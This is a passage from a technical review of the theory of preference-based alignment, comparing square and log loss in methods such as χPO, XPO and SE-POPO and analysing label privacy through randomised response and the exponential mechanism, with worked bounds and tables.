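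If instead y is more than 1 better than y′, then the interval has already produced an improvement of at least 1 over the opponent. On most prompts each interval therefore either ends close to the best response or moves at least 1 closer to it, and about Rmax intervals are enough. In total, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best reward after

Õ(d · Rmax⁷ · log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε²)

comparisons, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. For Rmax = 5, Rmax⁷ is about 78,000. A gap that contains e^(2Rmax)/√n, as in the offline theorems, requires a number of records proportional to e^(4Rmax), or about 490 million. The two figures come from different settings and leave out different constants, so only the growth in Rmax is comparable.

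Several conditions limit the result. It requires new comparisons during training, whereas an offline learner has only the pairs that π_ref produced. The regularisation strength β must shrink faster than 1/√T, which for a million rounds means well below 0.001, while the experiments use 0.1. The preference probability must be linear in the d features, but the sigmoid makes it nonlinear in a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of complexity but does not calculate it for such a model, where it could grow quickly with Rmax.

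Removing the exponential does not require log loss. The SE-POPO proof bounds the squared Hellinger distance from below by a multiple of (p − q)² and uses only the squared error after that. The least-squares proof gives an inequality of the same form, with larger constants, for data collected in rounds. SE-POPO with square loss should therefore have a bound with the same power of Rmax.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of the opponent by training Llama-3-8B with iterative DPO. After three rounds, the model beat the initial model in 91.2% of comparisons when both training responses came from the current policy, and in 89.4% when one came from the initial model. They report that the gap in average reward was larger, again in favour of using the current policy for both responses. Their table shows the opposite for the third round (−2.63 with both responses from the current policy, −0.02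 with one from the initial model), but the two entries were probably swapped, because DPO with both responses from the current policy scores −0.02 in their main results.

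## Turning reward error into a guarantee on the policy

Inverting the sigmoid gives a bound on err, the root-mean-square error in the reward difference over pairs of responses from π_ref. The last step of the proof turns this bound into a guarantee for the learned policy π̂. The choice of loss affects the guarantee only through err. Weng and colleagues state the theorem once for log loss and once for square loss, with the same right-hand side.

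### The theorem for χPO

For one pair of responses, let z* be the true reward difference, w the implicit reward difference of π̂, and z the value of w after clipping at ±2Rmax. Then err² = E[(z − z*)²], averaged over pairs from π_ref. The theorem measures how well the data cover a comparator policy π* by its single-policy concentrability,

C = E[π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)], averaged over responses a from π*.

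Zhou and colleagues adapted the theorem from Huang and colleagues. With J for the average true reward of a policy, it states that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (2Vmax/Rmax)√(C·err²) + βC + 2Vmax²err²/(βRmax²).

The term with √C comes from errors in the fitted reward on the comparator's responses. The term βC is a bias, because the penalty holds π̂ close to π_ref even when the fitted reward is exact. The last term measures the effect of overoptimisation, and it grows as β shrinks because a weaker penalty lets π̂ exploit errors in the fitted reward more.

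For Rmax = 1, Vmax = 2, C = 4 and err = 0.01, the sum of the last two terms is smallest at β ≈ 0.014. The bound is then 0.08 + 0.057 + 0.057 ≈ 0.19, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. In general the best choice is β = √(2/C)·Vmax·err/Rmax, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4.83 (Vmax/Rmax) √C · err.

Halving err therefore halves the bound under either loss. With Rmax = 5, Vmax = 10 and C = 4, the bound is 19.3·err. No gap can exceed 5, so the bound is informative only if err is below 0.26. For a million policies, with constants set to one and the sharper inequalities for the sigmoid, getting err that low takes about 1.1 million records under log loss and 35 million under square loss. At Rmax = 1, fewer than 200,000 records are enough under either loss.

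The reference policy has C = 1, so the theorem also guarantees that π̂ is never much worse than π_ref. A comparator that samples seven responses from π_ref and keeps the best has C ≈ 3.8 (N²/(2N − 1) for N samples without ties). If the comparator always gives the same response, C is one over the probability of that response under π_ref. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, C is about 10³⁰. The theorem is therefore useful for comparators that reweight responses π_ref already produces, but it gives almost no guarantee relative to a comparator that always gives a single ideal answer.

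### Why coverage of the comparator is enough

The proof starts from the fact that π̂ is optimal for its own implicit reward. Write r̂ for that reward, χ²(π) and KL(π) for the two divergences from π_ref, and

Ĵ(π) = E_π[r̂] − β(χ²(π) + KL(π)).

The derivative of Ĵ with respect to π(a | x) is r̂(x, a) − βφ(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)). χPO defines the implicit reward r̂ so that this derivative is zero at π̂. Since Ĵ is concave, π̂ maximises it over all policies. This holds for any choice of π̂, however the learner found it, so Zhou and colleagues can also use the theorem for a policy sampled at random to protect privacy.

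Because Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*), the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most the sum of two parts:

comparator: E[z* − w] + β(χ²(π*) + KL(π*)), with a from π* and b from π_ref

learned policy: E[w − z*] − β(χ²(π̂) + KL(π̂)), with a from π̂ and b from π_ref.

Both parts compare against a response from π_ref because preferences reveal only differences in reward.

The data bound the error on pairs from π_ref, whereas here one response comes from another policy π. Let err′ be the root-mean-square value of w − z* over pairs from π_ref, without clipping. Reweighting by π/π_ref and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

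E|w − z*| ≤ √(C_π) · err′, where C_π = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + 2χ²(π).

For the learned policy, C_π could be enormous. But the same quantity appears in its penalty, so its part of the gap is at most

√(C_π̂) · err′ − β(C_π̂ − 1)/2.

As a function of √(C_π̂) this is a parabola that opens downwards, and its maximum is err′²/(2β) + β/2. The coverage of the learned policy has dropped out. For the comparator, KL(π*) is at most log C by Jensen's inequality. Adding the two parts and using log C ≤ C/2 gives

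J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C · err′ + βC + err′²/(2β).

The last step is to account for clipping. If |w| is at most 2Rmax, clipping changes nothing. Otherwise, the clipped error is at least Rmax, and the unclipped error is at most Vmax + Rmax, hence at most 2Vmax. So on every pair, the unclipped error is at most 2Vmax/Rmax times the clipped error. Replacing err′ with (2Vmax/Rmax)·err gives the theorem with its exact constants.

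The conversion factor is larger than necessary. When Vmax ≥ 2Rmax, the largest ratio of unclipped to clipped error is Vmax/Rmax − 1, which occurs when z* = Rmax and w = Vmax. In the example with Vmax = 2, the factor falls from 4 to 1, and retuning β lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.05. This improvement applies equally to both losses.

### What the χ² penalty prevents

With a KL penalty alone, the cancellation in the proof fails, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose π_ref gives some response a probability of one in a million, and the fitted reward for it is too high by 1. This mistake alone produces an err of only 0.0014, since the response almost never appears in the data. A policy that moves half its probability to this response gains 0.5 in fitted reward. At β = 0.014, the KL penalty for this move is 0.09, while the χ² penalty is about 1,800.

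Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure of DPO with four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ probability 1/2, a₁ and a₂ probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest. The true reward is 1/2 for a₀, 1 for a₁ and 0 for the others. The learner considers this reward function and one other, which swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂. With probability about 14%, none of the n records contains a₁ or a₂. Both functions then fit the data equally well under either square loss or log loss, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

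Suppose it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n ≈ 0.032. χPO still gives a₀ a probability of 99.2%, and its expected reward falls short of a₀'s by 0.004. DPO at the same β puts nearly all its probability on a₂, which has zero reward, so its shortfall is 0.5. Raising β reduces DPO's shortfall, but only to about 0.03 at best, at β ≈ 0.14. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate example in which DPO fails for every β.

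The KL part of χPO's penalty keeps every probability positive but contributes almost nothing else to the guarantee. Huang and colleagues show that the same result holds with φ(u) = u + γ log u for any γ in (0, 1].

### Choosing β without knowing the coverage

The best β depends on err and C, neither of which the developer knows. Setting β = √2·Vmax·err/Rmax removes C from the formula for β and gives a guarantee against all comparators at once, but the bound grows like C instead of √C. This choice raises the bound only from 0.19 to 0.22 in the worked example, but from 0.10 to 0.33 when C = 100 and err = 0.001.

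If the policy class comes from a class of bounded reward functions, Huang and colleagues prove that a single β achieves the √C rate for every comparator simultaneously. They don't know how to find this β from data. Changing β also changes which policy the class must contain for realizability to hold.

A developer who switches loss should expect to retune β. The theoretical value of β is proportional to err, so a loss with a larger error needs a stronger penalty. Comparing the two losses at one fixed β, as experiments often do, can therefore favour either loss.

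### XPO: coverage that the learner creates

An offline learner has to avoid responses that the data don't cover, whereas an online learner can try them. XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues introduced in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, does this with one extra term in the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy and π_ref each write a response to the same prompt, and an annotator compares them. The learner then minimises

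log loss on all comparisons so far + γ Σ_i log π(b_i | x_i),

where b_i is the response from π_ref in round i and γ > 0 sets how strongly the learner explores.

The added term is a form of optimism. If π is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective for some reward function, its regularised value exceeds the average reward of π_ref by exactly β·KL(π_ref ‖ π). Lowering log π on reference responses raises this divergence. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the learner therefore picks one whose implicit reward predicts a large improvement over π_ref. If that prediction is wrong, the next comparisons are likely to provide evidence against it.

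Reversing the sign of the term turns optimism into pessimism and gives DPO with a supervised fine-tuning loss, a known offline method. Huang and colleagues show that this method has no matching guarantee unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition, which language models do not meet.

XPO's guarantee replaces concentrability with coverability,

C_cov = min over μ of the largest ratio π(a | x)/μ(a | x),

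where the largest ratio is over responses and policies in Π, and μ can be any distribution over responses. It is the coverage that the best possible dataset would have. For one prompt, C_cov equals the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives to that response. It therefore cannot exceed the number of policies or the number of responses. In the example with four responses it is at most 4, while a comparator that always plays a₁ has a concentrability of 2n = 2,000 under π_ref.

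As Weng and colleagues restate the result, after T rounds on clean labels the gap in regularised reward, J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂), is of order

(Vmax + Rmax) e^(2Rmax) log T · √(C_cov log(|Π|T/δ)/T).

Each new policy may favour responses that no earlier policy generated, so past comparisons may provide little information about the error on those responses. Coverability limits how often this can happen. The ratio of the squared error on the new policy's responses to the total squared error on past data, summed over all T rounds, is at most order C_cov log T.

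The algorithm returns the best policy from all rounds, which the learner cannot identify without knowing the true reward. But the proof bounds the average gap over rounds, so a policy from a random round satisfies the same bound in expectation.

The loss again enters the argument only through a bound on squared error, and Weng and colleagues use one theorem for both losses. They print the square-loss objective with a minus sign in front of the loss, but the argument requires a plus sign, since a minus sign would make the learner maximise its error.

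### Preferences without a reward

When preferences are cyclic, no response need be best, and the usual goal is a minimax winner, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Write ℓ*(π, π′) for the probability that π beats π′ minus the probability that it loses. The duality gap of π̂ is

DG(π̂) = max ℓ*(π, π̂) − min ℓ*(π̂, π),

with both extremes over π in Π. Since ℓ*(π̂, π) = −ℓ*(π, π̂), the duality gap is twice the largest margin by which any policy in the class beats π̂.

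Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of a single policy is not enough here. For example, suppose the data cover responses a and b, which tie, but never include c. In one case, c always beats a and ties with b, so b is a minimax winner. In the other, a and b swap roles, so a is a minimax winner. The data cover a winner in both cases, but they are the same data, so the learner cannot tell the cases apart. Whatever mixture of a and b it chooses, c beats that mixture by a margin of at least 1/2 in one of the cases. This cannot happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because two responses that tie do equally well against every opponent.

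Iterative χPO handles this case in two stages. It first fits a preference function from a class 𝓛 to the labels by least squares. It then runs self-play on m unlabelled prompts. In each round, a response earns a reward equal to its fitted margin over a response from the current policy π_t. The learner finds the next policy by another least-squares regression, which matches

(1 + 1/η)·β h_π − (β/η)·h_{π_t}

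to the difference in reward between two responses. Here h_π is the difference in φ(π/π_ref) between them, and η is a step size. The update penalises distance from π_ref and from π_t together.

On clean labels, the guarantee for the version of Zhou and colleagues reduces to

DG(π̂) ≲ min over C ≥ 1 of { subopt(C) + C·[Vmax log(|Π|/δ)/√m + √(log(|𝓛||Π|/δ)/n)] }.

The quantity subopt(C) is the extra margin over π̂ that an opponent can gain if its χ² divergence from π_ref is allowed to exceed C. A larger C includes more opponents but multiplies the statistical error. If the opponents with the largest margin over π̂ are well covered by π_ref, a small C is enough and the bound is close to a single-policy guarantee.

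With constants set to one, Vmax = 2, and a million each of policies, preference functions and labels, the label term is about 0.0055. The self-play term falls to that size only with about 37 million prompts, although these need no annotation. Log loss would give the same rate in the first stage.

### Square-loss oracles in interactive learning

Part of the case for square loss is that a body of earlier work already reduces interactive decisions to it. In *Beyond UCB* (2020), Foster and Rakhlin introduced SquareCB for contextual bandits with K actions. In each round an oracle predicts the cost of every action, and the learner takes each action with a probability that falls as its predicted cost rises above the lowest. If γ controls exploration, an action whose predicted cost exceeds the lowest by g has probability 1/(K + γg), and the action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remainder.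 The regret after T rounds is of order

√(K T · Reg_sq(T)),

where Reg_sq(T) is the oracle's total square loss minus that of the best function in the class. For a finite class F, some oracles achieve Reg_sq(T) of order log |F|. The oracle must achieve this on whatever sequence of contexts arrives. That is a different demand from the offline one, which is to minimise the loss on a fixed dataset.

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2022) extends the idea to comparisons, where the learner picks two responses and sees only which one wins. Regret in a round is the margin by which the best response to that context would beat the learner's choices on average. The regret bound has the same form, √(K T · Reg_sq(T)).

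Let ĥ(i, j) be the oracle's predicted margin of response i over j, h*(i, j) the true margin, and p the distribution from which the learner draws both responses. For any γ > 0,

|h*(i, j) − ĥ(i, j)| ≤ 1/(2γp_i) + (γ/2) p_i (h*(i, j) − ĥ(i, j))².

Averaging over j shows that the true margin of any response i over p is at most

Σ_j p_j ĥ(i, j) + 1/(2γp_i) + (γ/2) · (mean squared error of ĥ on pairs from p).

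The learner chooses p to make the first two terms small for every i at once. By the minimax theorem, it can keep them to at most K/(2γ), because if it knew the probabilities with which an opponent mixed over responses, it could copy that mixture, making the predicted margin zero and leaving exactly K/(2γ). Summing over rounds and choosing γ = √(KT/Reg_sq(T)) gives the bound, apart from a term for sampling noise.

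The argument needs the predicted margins to have small squared error, which a log-loss oracle also provides. The resulting guarantee depends on K, the number of possible responses, which is a problem for language models because K is extremely large. XPO's guarantee depends on coverability instead.

Sekhari and colleagues, in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), also let the learner choose when to request a comparison, which it does only when the functions consistent with earlier answers differ on the best action. Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other, and d the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations can each be poorly predicted from the ones before. Up to other factors, regret is of order min(√T, d/Δ), with about min(T, d²/Δ²) queries. For T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, these are 100 and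 10,000, so the learner requests a comparison in about one round in a hundred. The oracle's loss must match the link function, which means square loss for a linear link and log loss for the sigmoid link used in Bradley-Terry.

### Faster rates for regularised objectives

The χPO and XPO bounds require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the target. Several papers reduce this to 1/ε when the goal is regularised reward. The improvement follows from an identity for the KL-regularised objective,

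J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_β),

which one obtains by substituting r = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z into J_β(π). An error of e in the reward changes the log-probabilities of the fitted policy by about e/β. The KL divergence between two nearby policies is quadratic in that change, so the gap is of order e²/β.

Suppose two responses have equal reward and equal probability under π_ref, and β = 0.1. If the fitted reward difference is wrong by e = 0.1, the gap is 0.011. If e = 0.01, the gap is 0.00012, about 90 times smaller. The gap is roughly proportional to e², and e² shrinks like 1/n, so the gap does too.

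*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to prove the 1/ε rate for RLHF, for sufficiently small ε. It used log loss for preferences and least squares for observed rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu and colleagues) describes a 2025 result that gives regret of order log T for online learning from observed rewards, also using least squares, and another from the same year that gives the 1/ε rate offline with coverage of a single policy.

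*Greedy Sampling* itself obtains both rates from preferences with log loss, including preferences without a reward function. Its algorithm needs neither optimism nor pessimism and simply plays the optimal policy for the fitted model. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate optimum has a probability ratio to π_ref between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β), so responses from π_ref already cover all the candidates to some degree. The online regret bound for general preferences is of order

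e^(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

where N is the size of the class and d its eluder dimension. The first factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only when regularisation is strong too.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, by Wu and colleagues, extends the quadratic bound to other penalties, again with log loss. One of its algorithms adds an optimistic bonus and has regret of order (1/β)·K_f·d·log(NT/δ), where K_f depends on the penalty. The formula for K_f gives 1 for the usual KL penalty, less than 1 for a mixture of KL and χ², and up to the largest probability ratio to π_ref for forward KL. A second algorithm avoids computing the bonus and reaches a gap of order 1/T.

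Log loss and square loss both bound the squared reward error at order log |Π|/n, so the faster rate comes from the penalty rather than the loss. The penalty's strong convexity turns squared error into a suboptimality gap of the same order. Without a penalty, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two responses and move all the probability from one to the other, so the gap can be proportional to the error rather than to its square.

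The faster rate also disappears if the developer cares about true reward without the penalty. For any comparator π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂).

If the regularised gap is of order e²/β, the best choice of β is proportional to e, and the whole bound is then of order e, or 1/√n. The terms βC and err²/β in the χPO theorem balance in the same way.

The choice of loss still affects the constants, and it affects them more in the fast regime, where the gap depends on err² instead of err. At Rmax = 5, the sharper inequalities for the sigmoid give a bound on err about 5.7 times larger under square loss than under log loss. The bound in χPO's guarantee is larger by the same factor, but a bound proportional to err² is about 32 times larger.

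## Labels flipped at a known rate

An annotator's answer can reveal something private, such as a political view or a health problem. One protection is to flip some labels at random before the developer sees them. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it when fitting the model, but then needs more labels. Earlier published theory suggested that this correction required square loss or a specially built log loss. The ordinary likelihood has since turned out to work as well, and under strong privacy it is almost the same as the corrected square loss.

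### Randomised response

Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to get honest answers to sensitive survey questions. For a privacy level ε > 0, the annotator reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label with probability

f = 1/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 0.5, the flip rate f is 0.378. Any label the developer sees is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely under one true answer as under the other. A developer who first thought both answers equally likely can therefore become at most 62% sure of the true one. This guarantee is called ε-local differential privacy, "local" because the true label never leaves the annotator. Training on the flipped labels cannot weaken the guarantee as long as no step uses the true ones.

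The privacy guarantee covers one label and does not hide the prompt or the responses. It weakens when one person labels many pairs. Twenty labels at ε = 0.5 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10.

The factor c(ε) comes from a short calculation. Code the labels as +1 and −1, so that the true label y has mean h* = 2q − 1 on a given pair, and write ỹ for the reported label. Then

E[ỹ] = (1 − f)h* − f h* = (1 − 2f)h* = h*/c(ε), where c(ε) = 1/(1 − 2f) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

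Multiplying each reported label by c(ε) corrects the mean but increases the variance. A true label has variance 1 − h*², and a rescaled label has variance c(ε)² − h*².

| ε | Flip probability | c(ε) | c(ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 20.0 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 4.08 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 2.16 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

In the theorems, the number of labels must grow by the factor in the last column to keep the same error. At ε = 0.5, the factor is about 16.7. This is exact for evenly split pairs but too low for lopsided ones, whose clean labels have little noise. At the same ε, a pair with q = 0.9 needs about 45 times as many labels for an equally accurate estimate of its preference.

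Weng and colleagues point out that the same results apply to any random flipping at a known rate. If annotators mislabel 10% of pairs, then ε = log 9 ≈ 2.2 and c = 1.25. But the correction requires an accurate rate. If the developer assumes 15% when the true rate is 10%, the rescaled labels have mean 1.14h* instead of h*, and more data will not remove the error. Randomised response avoids this problem because its flip rate is set in advance.

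### Three corrections

If the developer ignores the flips and uses ordinary log loss, the fitted reward difference is the log-odds of the reported label, which never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.5, a pair with q = 0.9 gets a reward difference of 0.40 instead of 2.20, and one with q = 0.99 gets 0.49 instead of 4.60. The two responses keep their ranking, but a strong preference looks much like a mild one.

SquareχPO corrects the label. Zhou and colleagues minimise

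Σ (h_π(v) − c(ε)ỹ)², where h_π = 2p_π − 1.

Averaging one term over the random flip, with the true label y held fixed, gives

h_π² − 2y h_π + c(ε)² = (h_π − y)² + c(ε)² − 1.

The rescaled loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean square loss, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy.

The debiased log loss uses the same idea. With labels of 0 and 1, the rescaled label is t = (1 + c(ε)ỹ)/2, which at ε = 0.5 is either 2.54 or −1.54. Log loss is linear in the label, so replacing y with t gives an unbiased estimate of the clean log loss:

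−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p) = [(1 − f)·ℓ(ỹ) − f·ℓ(−ỹ)]/(1 − 2f),

where ℓ(ỹ) is the ordinary log loss for the label ỹ. One of the two terms now has a negative weight. For ỹ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−z)) − 1.54z, which falls without limit as the predicted reward difference z grows. A flexible policy that sees each pair only once could push it towards minus infinity. Clipping z prevents that, but the fit may then end up at the clipping limit on many pairs.

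The remaining correction leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. If a policy predicts p for the true label, it should predict

p̃ = (1 − 2f)p + f

for the reported one. The flipped-label log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to ỹ. Minimising it is maximum likelihood for the data that the developer actually has. Since p̃ always lies between f and 1 − f, the loss lies between −log(1 − f) and −log f, and these differ by exactly ε. Ordinary log loss is unbounded, but this version is bounded even without clipping.

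The three corrections have different gradients. These are the gradients with respect to z at ε = 0.5, for a record with ỹ = 1 and with the square loss written as (p − t)²:

| z | Rescaled square loss | Debiased log loss | Flipped-label log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.0125 | −2.54 | −0.0016 |
| 0 | −1.02 | −2.04 | −0.122 |
| 6 | −0.0076 | −1.54 | −0.0010 |

The gradients of the rescaled square loss and the flipped-label log loss are nearly proportional. Their ratio is 2c(ε)²p̃(1 − p̃), which stays between 7.8 and 8.3 because p̃ stays between 0.378 and 0.622. With an adjusted learning rate, the two should train almost the same model. Both have tiny gradients on confident mistakes, and neither is convex in z. The debiased log loss is convex in z, but it keeps a large gradient where the policy is confident and right.

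### The likelihood has a near-optimal rate

Weng and colleagues trace the preference for specially built losses to work on reward models by Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024). Chowdhury and colleagues first analysed the likelihood of the flipped labels, for rewards linear in known features, and obtained a rate slower than the best possible. They then designed the debiased log loss, which achieves the best possible rate. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, used the debiased loss in an analysis of RLHF and DPO, also under linear assumptions. SquareχPO then achieved the c(ε) factor for general policy classes. Together, these results made the likelihood itself seem to be the cause of the slower rate.

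Weng and colleagues show that the slower rate came from the analysis. Their proof treats the reported labels as clean data for a different class of predictors. Each policy predicts p̃_π for the reported label, and the true probability of that label is q̃ = (1 − 2f)q + f. If some policy in Π has p_π = q, then it also has p̃_π = q̃, so the new class is realizable without any further assumption. The clean Hellinger bound for maximum likelihood therefore applies, with probability at least 1 − δ:

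E[H²(p̃, q̃)] ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The squared Hellinger distance is at least (p̃ − q̃)². When one prediction is subtracted from the other, the added f cancels:

p̃ − q̃ = (1 − 2f)(p − q) = (p − q)/c(ε).

Flipping shrinks every difference in probability by exactly 1/c(ε), so

E[(p − q)²] ≤ 2c(ε)² log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million policies, 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound on the root-mean-square error in p is 0.058 for clean labels and 0.24 at ε = 0.5.

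Failing to reach the minimum loss also loosens the bound more than it would on clean data, because c(ε)² multiplies the excess loss too. At ε = 0.5, the loss on a record varies by only 0.5, and stopping 0.001 above the minimum average loss adds 0.017 to the bound on the squared error.

Replacing randomised response with another locally private mechanism for the labels would not remove the c(ε) factor. Weng and colleagues note that the known lower bounds hold for every locally private mechanism, and randomised response already matches their dependence on c(ε) and n.

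### Log loss gives up its advantage on lopsided pairs

On clean data, log loss has the tighter reward bound when Rmax is large, because it benefits from the low noise of labels on lopsided pairs. Randomised response adds noise to every pair, which reduces this advantage. For any two predictions between the flip rate f and 1 − f, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 1/(4f(1 − f)) times the squared difference. At ε = 0.5 this factor is only 1.06, so carrying the Hellinger distance through to the reward error would gain almost nothing, whereas on clean labels it would replace e^(2Rmax) with e^(Rmax). At ε = 5 the factor is about 38, and much of the gain returns.

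The earlier example with one unknown parameter θ, where half the pairs have x = 1 and half have x = 4, shows the same thing for the estimators themselves. These are the large-sample variances of the estimate of θ, multiplied by n:

| Privacy | Flipped-label log loss | Debiased log loss | Rescaled square loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 4.17 | 8.07 |
| ε = 5 | 5.08 | 5.18 | 8.38 |
| ε = 2 | 15.7 | 31.0 | 16.4 |
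| ε = 0.5 | 188 | 584 | 188 |

At ε = 2 square loss needs only 4% more data than log loss, and at ε = 0.5 the difference is too small to matter. Flipping raises the variance of log loss by a factor of 45, against 23 for square loss, because log loss has the lower variance when no labels are flipped.

The debiased log loss does worst at strong privacy, even though its average is exactly the clean log loss. Clean log loss can safely give a pair at x = 4 a large weight because the label there is almost certain. The debiased version keeps that weight, but its rescaled labels are about as noisy at x = 4 as at x = 1. At ε = 0.5, the debiased loss needs about three times as many labels as either alternative. The published bounds do not show this gap because they give the rate without the constants. The gap depends on some pairs having a large reward difference. If no reward difference exceeds 1,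 the three variances at ε = 0.5 are within about 2% of each other in any model with one parameter.

### PrivχPO and PrivXPO

The offline method of Weng and colleagues, PrivχPO, is χPO with the flipped-label log loss. It chooses the policy that maximises

Σ log[(1 − 2f)·P_π(ỹ | v) + f],

where P_π(ỹ | v) is the probability that the clipped predictor gives to the reported label. With f = 0 this is χPO. For any comparator π* with single-policy concentrability C, and a suitable β,

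J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ e^(2Rmax) · (Vmax/Rmax) · √C · c(ε) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

After the new probability bound, the proof is the same as for clean labels. One line of the published proof omits the 1/n, but the theorem includes it. SquareχPO has the same bound for private labels, so neither loss has a better published guarantee. At ε = 0.5, each bound is 4.08 times its clean-label value, and returning to that value requires 16.7 times as many labels.

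PrivXPO is the online counterpart. It collects comparisons as XPO does, except that each label passes through randomised response before it reaches the learner. The learner then minimises

c(ε)² · (flipped-label log loss on all comparisons so far) + γ Σ_i log π(b_i | x_i),

where the second term is XPO's exploration term. Flipping shrinks squared differences in probability by c(ε)², and the factor in front of the loss compensates for that. Without it, a γ chosen for the theorem's scale would give exploration too much weight relative to the labels. After T rounds, the bound on the gap in regularised reward is XPO's clean-label bound multiplied by c(ε). The factor Vmax + Rmax remains, because PrivXPO does not clip its predictions. This was the first guarantee for online alignment with private labels. Weng and colleagues also analyse the method with rescaled square loss and obtain the same dependence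 on c(ε).

For regularised reward, they outline how to make existing methods with faster rates private. The gap shrinks like c(ε)²/(βn), where n is the number of comparisons, multiplied by a coverage factor offline or an eluder-dimension factor online. The privacy factor c(ε) is squared because the gap is proportional to the squared error. At ε = 0.5, with the number of labels fixed, the bound is 16.7 times as large, compared with 4.08 times for true reward. But restoring the original bound takes 16.7 times as many labels for either reward.

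### Experiments with the three losses

Weng and colleagues compared the three corrections on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about the safety of responses. They trained GPT2-large on 1,442 pairs with labels privatised at ε = 0.5, using five random seeds for each loss. Llama3-70b then compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised model on 170 held-out prompts, for 2,550 comparisons in total.

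| Loss | Win rate against the supervised model | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped-label log loss | 61.45% | 2.81 |
| Debiased log loss | 61.95% | 2.50 |
| Rescaled square loss | 61.64% | 2.25 |

They report similarly close results on synthetic data about finance.

All three models beat the supervised one, so the labels remained useful even with 38% of them flipped. For toss-up pairs, 1,442 labels with this flip rate carry about as much information as 86 clean ones.

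The experiment is too small to show which loss is better. The difference between two average win rates has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, judging by the variation between seeds. The largest observed difference is 0.5 points, so a true difference of two or three points in either direction would fit the data. Reliably detecting a half-point difference would take roughly 150,000 independent comparisons per loss, and this experiment had 850, all on the same 170 prompts.

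There is also little reason to expect a difference in such runs. The flipped-label log loss and the rescaled square loss have nearly proportional gradients at ε = 0.5, and the gradient of the debiased loss is also proportional to theirs near z = 0, where training starts. An optimiser such as Adam is largely insensitive to the overall scale of a gradient. A more informative test would include many pairs with large reward differences and train until the policy becomes confident about them. According to the large-sample calculation, the debiased loss should then do worse than the other two.

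### When a trusted party holds the labels

Central differential privacy covers the case where annotators trust the developer with their true answers but not the people who will use or inspect the trained model. An algorithm satisfies it at level ε if replacing any one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. The record includes the prompt and both responses, so the guarantee protects them as well as the label.

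Zhou and colleagues achieve this with the exponential mechanism, a general method for choosing privately from a list of options. Write L(π) for the total square loss of a policy on the true labels, coded as ±1. Instead of taking the policy with the smallest L, the learner draws one at random, with

P(π) ∝ exp(−ε L(π)/8).

The 8 comes from how much one record can change L. Both h_π and y lie between −1 and 1, so (h_π − y)² lies between 0 and 4, and replacing a record changes L by at most 4. The weight of any policy therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights, which normalises the probabilities. The probability of any policy then changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

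The random draw costs little accuracy. A policy whose loss is more than s above the minimum has at most e^(−εs/8) times the weight of the best policy, so all such policies together have probability at most |Π|e^(−εs/8). This equals δ when s = (8/ε) log(|Π|/δ). The least-squares bound holds for every policy in the class at once, including a randomly drawn one, and adds 2s/n for the excess loss. With the sharper constant from the clean proof, and ignoring the small cost of combining two failure probabilities, the result is

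E[(h_π̂ − h*)²] ≤ 16(1 + 1/ε) log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The theorem of Zhou and colleagues carries this through to the policy:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ e^(2Rmax) · (Vmax/Rmax) · √C · (1 + 1/√ε) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Central privacy needs far fewer records than local privacy. It multiplies the required number by 1 + 1/ε, which is 3 at ε = 0.5 and 11 at ε = 0.1, whereas randomised response multiplies it by 16.7 and 401. Local privacy adds noise to every label, which the learner has to average out, while central privacy adds randomness only once, when the learner picks the policy.

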